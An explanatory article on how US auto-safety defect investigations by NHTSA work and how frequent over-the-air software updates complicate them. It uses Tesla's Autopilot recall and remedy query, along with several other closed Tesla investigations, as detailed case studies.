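# Regulatory investigations of products that change before the investigation ends

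## How a defect investigation works and how software updates outpace it

A product safety investigation is an inquiry by a public authority into whether something already on sale is dangerous enough that its maker must fix it. These inquiries often take years. When products were mainly mechanical, the delay could lead to deaths, but the product itself stayed the same. The brake pedal of a 2009 car was still the same pedal when an engineer tested it in 2018. Makers of cars, medical devices, cloud services and artificial intelligence (AI) models now change their software after the sale, in some cases every few weeks, so the product can be a different version by the time the investigation ends.

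Cars are a good first example because the United States investigates them in formal stages with published time targets, and auditors have measured how far the investigations overran. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the federal Department of Transportation (DOT), conducts these investigations.

### Certify first, investigate later

Unlike Europe and China, the United States does not require government approval of a new car model before it goes on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) traces the American system to two laws of 1966. NHTSA writes minimum standards for parts such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags, and the maker certifies that its cars meet them. NHTSA then buys some vehicles from dealers and tests them, as its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* explains.

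Tesla's Cybercab, a car without the usual steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, went through this process in 2026. On September 3 Tesla put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, and told NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting every applicable standard. The agency opened an inquiry the same day, after the cars had entered service, to examine the process and data behind the certification, according to its opening notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

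A car can meet every standard and still have a safety defect, such as steering that fails at speed. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), a defect relates to safety when it involves an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury if a crash happens. The law requires a maker that knows of such a defect, or should know, to report it to NHTSA within five working days and offer owners a free remedy. The declaration and remedy together make up a recall, and the remedy can be just an over-the-air update, a software change sent to cars without a workshop visit.

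The definition does not specify how many crashes or deaths make a risk unreasonable. In practice, NHTSA's staff weigh how severe the failure is, how often it happens and whether a driver would notice it coming. Before opening a case, they combine these factors in a colour-coded grid. A fault that can kill without warning is rated red from the second of five frequency levels upward, while a fault that a driver would notice and that causes moderate injuries at worst is rated red only at the fifth. The grid helps staff rank cases but does not determine whether a risk is legally unreasonable.

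The government bears the burden of proof. NHTSA can formally decide that a defect exists and order a recall, and if the maker still refuses, the Department of Justice can sue in federal court. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about truck wheels that broke, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government must show a significant number of failures but does not have to identify the engineering cause, since the part's performance record can be enough. That rule helps the government a great deal when the part stays the same, but the performance record of software may cover many versions that are in effect different products.

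### From complaint to recall query

**Complaints and crash reports.** The process starts with data that NHTSA receives whether or not anyone suspects a defect. Owners file complaints, and manufacturers regularly report deaths, injuries, warranty claims and field failures. From April 2025 to March 2026 owners filed 76,304 complaints, according to NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics*, and the agency opened 38 investigations. At this stage staff only have to establish a pattern worth investigating, meaning incidents that appear to share the same fault and the same consequence.

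Automated driving has an extra reporting channel, the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in June 2021. Companies must report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, was running within 30 seconds of the impact. In 2025, NHTSA amended the order to give companies five days instead of one to report the more serious crashes, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because the car was towed. NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* lists further streamlining of crash reporting among the agency's plans. The order still gives investigators crash data much sooner than quarterly reports do.

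**Preliminary evaluation and information request.** A formal case normally opens with a preliminary evaluation, which NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (the defects office) for years aimed to finish in 120 days. Its main tool is the information request, a letter asking the maker for technical documents and its own records of complaints, crashes and claims. The dataset description for NHTSA's *Investigations* (2025) also lists part sales and "modifications", and for software the record of modifications may be the most important item. The investigator then decides whether this evidence supports a finding of unreasonable risk or the case needs more work.

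A case that needs more work becomes an engineering analysis, for which the audited target was one year. At this stage, investigators can commission inspections and surveys, run tests at the agency's vehicle research centre in Ohio, and request information from other makers for comparison. They aim to establish the character and scope of the defect firmly enough to press for a recall. If the evidence supports a recall and the maker has not acted, a panel of agency experts may review the file before NHTSA sends a letter requesting one.

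**Recall.** Few cases reach that letter. Makers usually declare the defect before the investigation ends, and many recalls begin without a formal investigation. In the same four quarters, there were 38 investigations and 1,008 recalls. The maker's recall report must describe the defect, the vehicles affected, the risk and the planned remedy. The maker must also notify owners within 60 days and, for at least six quarters, report the share of vehicles repaired.

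**Recall query.** NHTSA can open a recall query if there are signs that a recall covered too few vehicles or that the remedy does not work. Ford's Super Duty pickups are a recent example, though the case resembles those from before the software era. In 2018, NHTSA opened an investigation into power tailgates that opened while the trucks were moving. It closed the investigation when Ford announced a recall, then opened a recall query in 2021 to check the remedy. The target for a recall query was also 120 days.

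### How long it really takes

The best evidence on duration is a 2023 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety*. The auditors randomly sampled 27 of the 69 cases that the defects office opened in 2018 and 2019. They skipped 2020, when the office introduced new procedures, and selected eight of the 31 cases from 2021 by judgment, favouring those that began early in the year.

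Of the 27 older cases, 26 missed their targets. Preliminary evaluations had been open for 617 days on average against a target of 120, engineering analyses for 1,001 days against 365, and recall queries for 488 against 120. Seven of the eight newer cases also missed their targets. The 2021 averages were lower, at 296 days for preliminary evaluations and 307 for the single engineering analysis. But half of those cases, and 11 of the 27 older ones, were still open when the auditors counted, so their final durations will be longer.

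The sample is small, and nearly all the cases involve mechanical defects such as rusting fuel tank shields, failing seat belt webbing and bad welds. It cannot show whether software investigations run faster or slower, but it does show the institution's ordinary pace at the time.

Staff told the auditors that the delays came from limited resources, an unprecedented increase in correspondence, and the time management took to review and approve documents. Leaders also wanted more time to word refusals tactfully when the office rejected public petitions for investigations. Handling manufacturers' requests for extensions and analysing their data took time too. In one case the office agreed to an extension in April 2021 but did not draft the memorandum recording it until October, four months after the answer was due. Leaders also said that thoroughness takes time, which is fair but does not explain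 why the memorandum was drafted so late.

NHTSA disputed the inference more than the figures. Its deputy administrator, Sophie Shulman, replied that the agency does not wait for a case to close before holding a manufacturer accountable, and that it deliberately keeps some cases open to monitor a recall or legal settlement. If that is right, the average overstates how long a dangerous fault goes without any response, though the public still waits just as long for a finding.

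The auditors made 12 recommendations. NHTSA accepted most of them, said it had already carried out half, and refused one, a standard procedure for negotiating outcomes with makers. The federal audit register lists all 12 as "resolved but open pending implementation" and gives no later status (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2023). After the auditors asked NHTSA to consider whether its time targets were realistic, it raised them from four months to eight for a preliminary evaluation or recall query, and from 12 months to 18 for an engineering analysis. The 2018–2019 averages would miss the new targets too. In 2011 the auditors had recommended that the office write down its reasons whenever a case overran, and a follow-up by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) returned to the same point.

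Staffing has since fallen. NHTSA's 2023 budget request sought 26 more posts for the defects office, and the agency as a whole grew from 675 employees in 2023 to 805 in fiscal 2024, according to Fortune (2025). The Trump administration then introduced programmes that paid federal staff to leave, and Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025) reported the loss. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said the department had cut no safety-critical employees. By January 2026 NHTSA reportedly had 554 active employees, down from a 2024 peak that the Congressional Research Service puts at 790. NHTSA's own budget figures, which count full-time equivalents, fall from 782 in 2025 to 590 in 2026 and 544 in the 2027 request, though the last drop comes from moving 59 support posts to a central fund.

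These counts don't list the defects office separately, so the effect on investigations is uncertain. Earlier staff growth did not clearly help. The office's investigating and supporting divisions grew from 54 people in 2016 to 88 in 2021, while the number of new investigations stayed flat at about 17 preliminary evaluations and four or five engineering analyses a year. NHTSA would say that the extra people were securing recalls without formal cases. Still, an agency with 30% fewer people seems unlikely to get faster.

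### Versions per investigation

The mismatch with software comes down to a division. If an investigation lasts *D* days and the maker ships an update every *u* days, the product passes through about *D*/*u* versions before the investigation ends. With monthly updates, 617 days spans about 20 versions. Monthly is an assumption here, and the count scales with it:

| Length of investigation | Update every two weeks | Every month | Every quarter |
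|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation, old target (120 days) | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Preliminary evaluation, current target (8 months) | 17 | 8 | 3 |
| Preliminary evaluation, 2018–2019 average (617 days) | 44 | 20 | 7 |
| Engineering analysis, old target (365 days) | 26 | 12 | 4 |
| Engineering analysis, current target (18 months) | 39 | 18 | 6 |
| Engineering analysis, 2018–2019 average (1,001 days) | 72 | 33 | 11 |

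A case that went through both stages at the average pace would take 1,618 days, or about 53 monthly versions, though this is only a rough guide because it adds averages from different sets of cases. The first row matters more because it shows that even if an agency always met its old 120-day target, four monthly versions would be released in that time. Meeting deadlines alone would not solve the problem, since the agency would need to finish in a month to stay within one version.

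Not every update touches the feature under investigation, and a maker may send a version to only some of its cars, so the division gives an upper limit on the number of relevant changes. But the investigator does not know in advance which updates matter and needs crash data to find out. Suppose a fault causes two reported crashes a month, and an update after ten months halves the rate. The investigator then sees 20 crashes in the ten months before the update and 10 in the ten months after. If the update had done nothing and the cars had driven the same distance in both periods, a drop at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in twenty. So 20 months of data are barely enough to detect that one update halved the crashes. Comparing one monthly version with the next would mean comparing two crashes with one, which is too few to tell whether the update helped.

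### What an update disturbs

A crash is evidence about the software version that was running at the time. NHTSA encourages people who complain to provide the vehicle identification number, photos, repair orders and police reports. These identify the car, which is nearly enough for a mechanical fault. For a software fault, the investigator also needs to know what was installed that day, and usually has to get that from the maker. In one case in the audit, the defects office asked a maker for its assessment of the defect and about modifications to the design. After the maker announced a recall, the office accepted production, warranty and complaint figures instead, and never received an answer about the modifications.

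Updates can also make test results ambiguous. If engineers in Ohio test a car that has updated itself since the crashes and do not find the fault, they cannot tell without the old software whether the maker has fixed it or they have failed to reproduce it.

Even when investigators have good evidence about an old version, someone will ask whether the defect still exists. NHTSA already considers failure trends. It closed a case about seat belt guides in 2014 and 2015 Jeep Grand Cherokees and Dodge Durangos partly because failures were declining, there were no injuries, and occupants could notice the problem. A falling failure rate in a plastic part is some reason to expect a low rate later, but a software failure rate may have fallen because of an update, and the next update can raise it again. Fixing a defect during a case does not cancel the maker's earlier duty to report a defect it knew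 about, but it does make the case much less urgent.

A software remedy can be replaced by the next version within weeks, whereas an inspector can check years later that a new steering part is still in place. Even if the maker has reported nearly every car as repaired, soon none of them may be running the software that counted as the repair. This happened with Tesla's recall of its Autopilot driver-assistance system. In a recall query, the regulator then has to decide whether to judge the remedy as the maker first described it or the software the cars are running now.

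Software updates can strengthen or weaken a maker's incentive to fix faults early. An over-the-air update costs far less than a workshop campaign, so a maker has less reason to resist fixing a fault. It can also repair cars whose owners would never have answered a recall letter. NHTSA says its regular talks with makers have already led them to recall vehicles earlier in their useful life, and cheaper remedies should strengthen that effect.

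On the other hand, a maker facing an investigation that will probably last 20 months can wait, watch the complaints and quietly release an improvement if the case gets serious. The auditors describe a similar case involving paper bulletins. Before moving the case forward, the defects office gave the maker three months to get more cars repaired through a service bulletin, which did not require anyone to warn owners. The office later decided to investigate anyway, and the recall came late. Damavandi and Astvansh (2024) point out that deciding when to open and close investigations is already a dilemma for a regulator, partly because it is short of staff and analytical capability. Frequent updates make those decisions harder because the regulator has a new reason to wait after each one. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how likely the maker thinks NHTSA is to examine the earlier versions.

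Regulators in different fields use three tools against these problems, often together. Snapshot evaluation means testing one fixed version of a product and drawing conclusions about that version only. Continuous monitoring is a duty to collect and report data on the product's behaviour for as long as it is in use. The Standing General Order is a partial example. Change control sorts changes into those the maker may make alone, those it must report and those that need prior approval. American car regulation has very little change control, because a maker that certifies its own cars generally also decides when to change their software.

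## Tesla Autopilot: a recall whose remedy kept changing

Tesla's Autopilot has gone through every stage of an American defect investigation, from preliminary evaluation to recall query, and Tesla kept updating it throughout. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla classes it as Level 2 on the automation scale of the engineering society SAE, which means the car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

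### From emergency vehicles to driver attention

NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation, PE21020, on August 13, 2021. According to Tesla's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*, the evaluation concerned eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer engaged. By October, Tesla had already updated its software to improve Autopilot's ability to detect emergency vehicles, and NHTSA asked that month why it had not issued a recall for the updates (Carrier Management, 2021). Tesla requested confidential treatment for its entire response to the agency's first long letter of questions.

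An investigation limited to how well the software detected emergency vehicles might have ended up covering an old version, but the drivers had also failed to react. In 2022 NHTSA said that in nine of 11 earlier crashes it had found no driver engagement, and no visual or chime alert, until the last minute before the collision. In four, the car gave no alerts during the final stretch of Autopilot use, according to Claims Journal's *US Agency Seeks Updated Responses from Tesla in Autopilot Probe* (2023). On June 8, 2022, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, EA22002, partly to study how Autopilot might undermine the driver's supervision.

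The agency then had to keep asking what had changed. In July 2023, two years into its investigation of inattentive drivers, NHTSA asked Tesla for an update on all changes related to driver attention. On July 26 it sent a Special Order, a formal demand for information, about a possible version of Autopilot that drivers could use without applying any force to the steering wheel, according to Drive Tesla's *NHTSA raises concerns over hands-free version of Autopilot*. The car used that force as one way to check that the driver was paying attention. *Tesla Receives Special Order From NHTSA Concerning Autopilot Probe* (Dnistran, 2023) reports that Tesla had until August 25 to answer or face fines of up to $26,315 a day.

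Tesla and the agency met several times between October 16 and December 4, 2023, to discuss the agency's tentative conclusions. On December 12, Tesla filed recall 23V-838, covering 2,031,220 vehicles, or nearly every Tesla on American roads. The investigation had begun 28 months earlier, although the target durations for its two stages totaled about 16 months.

### What the crashes had in common

Before the recall, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use at the time or just before. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), staff studied onboard video, event data recorders and data logs in depth for 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022. For the other 510, which Tesla reported under the Standing General Order in the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's narratives and had video and logs for only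 some.

| Type of crash | Jan 2018 – Aug 2022 | Aug 2022 – Aug 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla struck something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 53 | 92 | 145 |
| Driver apparently cancelled Autosteer by accident while cruise control stayed on | 55 | 56 | 111 |
| Set aside | 195 | 294 | 489 |
| All | 446 | 510 | 956 |

NHTSA set aside about half of the crashes because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, the data were insufficient, or, in 75 cases, the car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious driver-assistance system. Of the 467 that remained, the deadliest were the 211 frontal collisions, which killed 14 people in 13 crashes and injured at least 49.

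Investigators had enough data on 109 of the frontal collisions to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The time was at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was at least ten, and under two seconds in eight. A car at 70 miles an hour covers more than 500 feet in five seconds. Investigators could also reconstruct what the driver did in 135 incidents. The driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78%. These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for staying engaged before they crashed.

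These figures are good evidence that many of the crashes were avoidable, but they can't show how often Autopilot drivers stop paying attention, because crash files don't include drivers who looked up in time to brake. NHTSA also couldn't calculate a reliable crash rate. Tesla's cars generally send crash data automatically only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deployed in only 18% of police-reported US crashes in 2021. NHTSA found some Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned of this way. It therefore examined the circumstances of each crash instead of relying on simple comparisons of Tesla's crash count with other makers'.

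### A defect that outlives its version

The crash evidence covers more than five and a half years of software. A fault in one release could not explain all of it, and there were too few crashes to judge each release separately. NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), instead described the defect as a mismatch in the design. Autopilot did little to make sure that the driver was watching, but it was easy to switch on and took a lot of control of the car, which invited the driver to trust it. This led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

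NHTSA supported this by comparing Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems. In the other systems it tested, lane centring paused when the driver nudged the wheel, then resumed by itself. Autopilot resisted the nudge and then switched Autosteer off, which can discourage drivers from helping to steer. Other makers also used more modest names, with words such as "assist". NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an industry outlier.

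A software update that improves the car's driving does not remove a mismatch like this. Suppose Tesla ships a version that recognises fire engines twice as well. A defect defined as "fails to see fire engines" may then be gone, and someone has to test the new version to find out, whereas a defect defined as weak supervision of the driver remains. It could even be worse, since a driver who trusts the car more has less reason to watch the road. Investigators can also check for weak supervision by sitting in the car and seeing when the warnings come, without waiting for new crashes. NHTSA justified its definition by the crash evidence and the comparison with other makers, not as a way round software updates, but the definition had that effect.

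Tesla's recall was just as broad. In the NHTSA recall form, Tesla listed the defective component as all versions of Autosteer before the remedy, in cars built as far back as October 2012, and estimated that 100% of the vehicles had the defect. The recall could go ahead without anyone establishing which release had been running in each crash.

The evidence that the defect persisted is stronger across hardware versions than across software versions. NHTSA said that it saw the pattern in all Tesla models and hardware versions, but it published no breakdown by software version. The closest substitute is a comparison of its earlier and later sets of crashes. Frontal collisions fell from 57% of crashes of the three relevant types in the earlier set to 31% in the later one, while crashes from lost grip rose from 21% to 43%. Tesla's updates may have made frontal collisions rarer, or the new reporting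 rules may have brought in more crashes of other kinds. Without mileage for each period, it is impossible to tell which from the counts. The agency judged that the later crashes supported similar conclusions.

NHTSA also never stated how much driver engagement would be enough, such as by setting a maximum time that a driver may look away before the car responds. This made it easy to apply the same definition of the defect to each new version, but there was no agreed test for deciding that Tesla had cured it.

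### Tesla's recall and its five parts

Tesla wrote in the recall report that it did not concur with the agency's analysis and was recalling the cars "in the interest of resolving" the investigation. It described the defect more cautiously than the agency had, saying that in certain circumstances Autosteer's controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse by the driver. It added that the driver is the operator of the vehicle and must keep their hands on the wheel at all times. Tesla had identified nine warranty claims that might be related. The company has repeatedly said that Autopilot does not make a car self-driving and is meant for a fully attentive driver, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

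NHTSA later said that its work "aligns with" the conclusion in Tesla's filing. The wording does align, but the two still disagreed about why drivers misused Autopilot. Tesla attributed the misuse to drivers failing to follow its instructions, while NHTSA saw it as a predictable result of the system's design. The difference affects what counts as a remedy. Under Tesla's view, clearer warnings and penalties for careless drivers are a reasonable answer even if drivers ignore them, whereas under NHTSA's view the remedy works only if drivers pay more attention. Because Tesla recalled the cars voluntarily, no court had to decide whether a mismatch of this kind is legally a safety defect.

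The remedy was an over-the-air update, starting with software version 2023.44.30. NHTSA listed its five parts in a letter of May 6, 2024, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

| Problem | What Tesla changed |
|---|---|
| Drivers confused about whether Autosteer is on | An optional setting that starts Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With it on, accidentally overriding the steering also cancels cruise control, and the car slows noticeably |
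| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic controls off the highway |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | More monitoring in the moments after it starts |
| Drivers stop paying attention later on | A one-week suspension of Autopilot after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
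| Alerts too small and too far away | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

Nearly all of this deals with supervising the driver, which is only one side of the mismatch. Tesla could also have limited what Autopilot does, for example by preventing its use off the highway. It still let drivers use the system there, but checked them more strictly.

The recall reached cars quickly. Tesla had reported 1,821,966 cars as remedied by the end of March 2024 and 2,007,492, or 98.8%, by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). These figures count the cars that received the update and do not measure whether it worked.

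### Why NHTSA opened a recall query

On April 25, 2024, 135 days after Tesla filed the recall, NHTSA closed the engineering analysis and opened a recall query, RQ24009, into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA gave several reasons for the query in its opening notice, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), and in the May letter.

One was that the crashes had continued. NHTSA had found 20 in cars with the remedy installed, of which nine were frontal collisions, six involved lost grip and five followed an accidental steering override. The opening notice lists no injuries or deaths among them. These crashes gave the agency reason to ask whether the remedy was adequate, but on their own they are very little evidence of whether it helped. In the last year of its earlier review, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 80 in 135 days. Twenty is far fewer, but the counts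 are not comparable, because the update reached many cars only partway through the period and NHTSA described its analysis as preliminary.

The agency's vehicle research centre in Ohio had also tested cars before and after the update. With the cabin camera covered, its engineers found no difference in when driver warnings began. This is more direct evidence than the crash count because it does not depend on how many people were driving or what they were doing. However, the test cannot show whether warnings came earlier when the camera had a clear view of the driver's face. The result still matters for any car without a working camera, and NHTSA went on to ask Tesla what role the camera played and what happened when owners declined to share its data.

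The single-pull setting was off by default in cars that received the recall update after sale, so owners had to find it in a menu and turn it on. They could turn it off just as easily, and the agency's engineers did so while driving. Drivers who don't realise that Autosteer can cancel itself are unlikely to look for a setting that deals with it. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, questioned in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* how something drivers had to switch on themselves could be a remedy. He also doubted that much analysis supported the claim that the changes would improve safety.

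Under the heading "Remedy Permanence", NHTSA raised a problem peculiar to software. Tesla had changed the third part of the remedy, the extra monitoring just after Autopilot starts, by adjusting its sensitivity and its sample window, presumably the stretch of time over which the car judges whether the driver is attentive. NHTSA did not say whether the new settings were stricter or looser. Either could be defensible. Looser settings might make drivers take alarms more seriously by reducing false ones, but they might also let more drivers look away.

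The recall report was too vague to determine whether Tesla was still providing the remedy it had promised. In it, Tesla committed to "additional checks upon engaging Autosteer" without giving any numbers, and almost any setting stricter than the old software would fit that description. Tesla could therefore change how the remedy behaved without departing from the text of the recall, and the agency had to find out afterwards what had changed and why.

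### Fixes outside the recall

Tesla had also shipped related fixes that were not part of the recall. NHTSA calls these non-remedy updates, and for this query it defined them as any update from September 1, 2023, onwards that relates or may relate to Autopilot crashes, including updates still in development. NHTSA knew of one meant to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, when a car loses grip on a film of water. It also knew of one meant to reduce high-speed collisions in captive turn lanes, which force traffic to turn.

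Crashes from loss of traction, including hydroplaning, were the most common of the three types in the later part of NHTSA's review, and NHTSA had raised the conditions behind both updates with Tesla before the recall. Yet none of the five parts of the remedy deals directly with slippery roads, which Tesla addressed in a separate update.

A manufacturer has none of a recall's reporting duties when it ships an ordinary update, so owners may never learn that there was a safety problem, and the agency gets no completion figures. Ordinary updates also make it harder to judge whether the recall worked. If crashes fall after Tesla has shipped both the remedy and a hydroplaning fix, the agency cannot tell from the total alone which one caused the drop.

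A prompt fix does not cancel a maker's duty to recall. NHTSA questioned Tesla about this in October 2021, over the emergency-vehicle update, and asked much the same question in 2024. There is still a case for leaving makers free to ship safety fixes without a recall. Engineers improve software constantly, and if every safety improvement amounted to admitting a defect, a cautious company would ship fewer of them or delay them for legal review. A fix that arrives this week without a recall may prevent more crashes than one that arrives next year with one.

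### What the agency asked for

In its May 2024 letter, NHTSA made 17 numbered requests, many of them intended to reconstruct how the product had changed. For every car, Tesla had to supply the software, firmware and hardware versions and the dates on which it sent and installed the recall update. For each crash after the recall, the agency asked which firmware the car was running and whether the remedy was installed at the time.

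NHTSA asked Tesla for every change since July 1, 2023, that might affect driver attention or the car's ability to detect hazards, with the version names before and after, the reason for the change and any part of the remedy it touched. It also asked for the same details about changes planned for the next 120 days. This was close to the reporting side of change control, but it was a single request and gave NHTSA no power to hold back an update.

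For each update outside the recall remedy, Tesla had to explain why it had left the update out and state how many crashes it had expected the update to prevent and how many the update had prevented. If Tesla did not intend to file a recall covering the update, it had to give its technical or legal basis. Tesla could be fined up to $27,168 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $135.8 million, if it did not answer fully.

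Of NHTSA's requests, the one for mileage does the most to fix the weakness in the crash counts. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage from January 2021 to the recall, with and without Autopilot in use. For the period after the recall, it asked for weekly figures, split into miles on Autopilot with the remedy, miles on Autopilot without it, and all other miles. Dividing crashes by miles gives a crash rate, and the weekly split lets investigators compare cars with and without the remedy in the same week, when weather and traffic were similar.

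The useful period for that comparison was short. By the end of March 2024, only about 209,000 cars, a tenth of the total, still lacked the remedy, and those were probably unusual cars, perhaps rarely driven or seldom connected to the internet. After that, the only large comparison group is the same fleet at an earlier date, running different software. Even a clear result would be an average across several versions of the remedy, unless investigators also split the miles by version, which would leave few crashes in each group.

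Tesla's first response arrived on the due date, July 1, 2024. Tesla asked for confidential treatment of all of it, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) records that the agency later extended the deadline for seven questions, including the one about non-remedy updates, to August 28 because Tesla had to adapt its files to NHTSA's new upload portal. NHTSA then allowed another week, to September 4, for the attachments on those updates because of technical difficulties with the portal. The delays were short, and NHTSA's portal caused at least part of them.

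As of early December 2026, NHTSA appears to have published nothing further on the query, including any closing document or finding on whether the remedy works, so the query was probably still open more than 31 months after it began. The changing software may not be the main reason the query has taken so long. NHTSA opened a recall query into loss of power brake and steering assistance two months before this one and did not close it until May 11, 2026, according to its *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026).

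## Other Tesla investigations: three closed after updates, one escalated

Between March and June 2026, NHTSA closed three other Tesla investigations, on unexpected braking, remote parking and power steering, after Tesla had changed the cars' software. It moved a fourth, on how Full Self-Driving (FSD) performs in poor visibility, to an engineering analysis, even though Tesla had developed an update for that fault too.

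### Unexpected braking

In mid-2021 Tesla began switching its driver-assistance systems from cameras and radar to cameras alone. By November, owners of new Model 3 and Model Y cars were complaining that the cars braked for no reason while cruise control, Autopilot or FSD was on, which drivers call phantom braking. In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds on a highway, often in sunshine, with shadows on the road and nothing ahead in the lane. NHTSA had 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by February 16, 2022, when it opened preliminary evaluation PE22002, covering 695,000 cars.

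NHTSA closed its investigation of unexpected braking on June 29, 2026, after 1,594 days, without moving past the preliminary stage. According to the closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), Tesla released updates in February and March 2022 meant to reduce the braking. The agency counted 45 reports in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 up to the closure.

It is unclear whether the updates reduced complaints, because NHTSA gave no yearly figures for 2022 and 2023, the two years that matter most. Owners filed 1,182 complaints in all, 314 of them before the investigation opened and 67 from 2024 onwards. If the yearly figures count the same kind of complaint as the total, about 800 came between the opening and the end of 2023. At the pace of the seven weeks before the opening, about 200 of those would have arrived by the end of March 2022 and about 600 after both updates had begun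 to go out. NHTSA noted that complaints rose around a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage, so the true split could be quite different.

Publicity makes the fall in complaints hard to interpret. It may have inflated the peak, so that part of the later decline only reflects fading news coverage. It may also have hidden an early improvement, if the updates sharply reduced the braking in spring 2022 while headlines prompted owners to report older incidents. Tesla also shipped four more years of software after the two updates, and some drivers probably got used to the braking or stopped using the feature. Still, complaints fell from more than four a day in early 2022 to about one every 19 days in 2025. Fading interest alone seems unlikely to explain a drop that large, so the cars probably did improve, but nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell how much of the improvement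 came from the two updates.

A better test would divide false braking events by miles driven for each software version and check whether the rate dropped abruptly when each update arrived. NHTSA requested much of this data in *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), sent 29 months into the case. It asked for the software version in place at each incident, its installation date and the car's mileage, along with production and software data on 2023 and 2024 cars for comparison. The agency has published no rates by version.

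NHTSA closed the case because the hazard was low. After removing duplicates, it had about 25,900 reports from owners and Tesla, one for every 27 cars, and identified no collisions. The cars stayed in their lanes, and drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. If every reported event had the same independent chance of causing a crash, zero crashes in 25,900 events would put that chance below about one in 8,600, with 95% confidence. This estimate would be too low if some drivers were hit from behind and nobody connected the crash with the braking. NHTSA recorded the case as closed "without a manufacturer action", so it did not formally credit the updates.

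### Remote parking

Actually Smart Summon lets an owner use a phone app to move the car a short distance through a parking lot with no one at the wheel. On January 6, 2025, NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24033 into about 2.6 million cars with the feature. The agency eventually counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, none of which injured anyone. The cars mostly hit parking gates, short bollards and neighboring parked vehicles, typically early in a session, when the app did not show the user everything around the car.

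Tesla released six updates during the investigation, which NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) lists with dates and release numbers:

| Release date | Number of updates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January 15, 2025 | 2 | Detect a blocked camera |
| January 20 and 30, 2025 | 2 | Stop the new check from missing snow or condensation |
| February 6, 2025 | 1 | React better to moving gates |
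| November 20, 2025 | 1 | Add object detection from a separate neural network |

Tesla had to start correcting its first fix, the January 15 software, after five days. An engineer who had bought a car to test that version would hardly have had time to try it in snow.

NHTSA tied the first five updates to only three named incidents. In two, snow covered the forward cameras and the car hit a parked vehicle, and in the third the car failed to yield to a garage gate arm. The November update may have helped with bollards and parked cars, which accounted for many more of the impacts, but NHTSA did not publish incident counts from before and after it. The agency closed the case on April 3, 2026, because incidents were rare and minor. It noted that a fraction of 1% of the millions of Summon sessions had led to an incident.

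Unlike the braking case, this one is recorded as closed with over-the-air updates from Tesla. Because every owner of an affected car received all six updates, it is clear what Tesla changed and when, but much less clear whether the cars now hit fewer bollards.

### Power steering

The steering case began on July 28, 2023, after 12 owners of 2023 Model 3 and Model Y cars reported losing control of the steering. By February 1, 2024, when NHTSA moved it to an engineering analysis, the agency had about 2,200 reports, not counting duplicates. One driver had failed to complete a right turn and hit another vehicle, and more than 50 cars had reportedly been towed. NHTSA's *Loss of steering control* (2024) also summarizes interviews with owners. Of those whose steering failed above 5 miles an hour, half said they could not turn the wheel at all, at speeds of up to 75.

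According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-092* (2025), a voltage surge could overstress components on a power steering circuit board. On October 19, 2023, 83 days after the investigation opened, Tesla began sending cars software that prevented the surge. NHTSA escalated the case three and a half months later, and its notice did not mention the update.

Tesla decided on a recall only on January 16, 2025, after nearly all the cars had received the fix. A foreign regulator that Tesla did not name had opened its own inquiry in December 2023 and concluded that the fault required a recall. Tesla then recalled the affected cars in every market, saying it wanted to avoid confusing customers. Tesla stated in its *Revised Chronology of the Defect Determination for SB-25-00-004* that the recall was "not in response to NHTSA's investigation".

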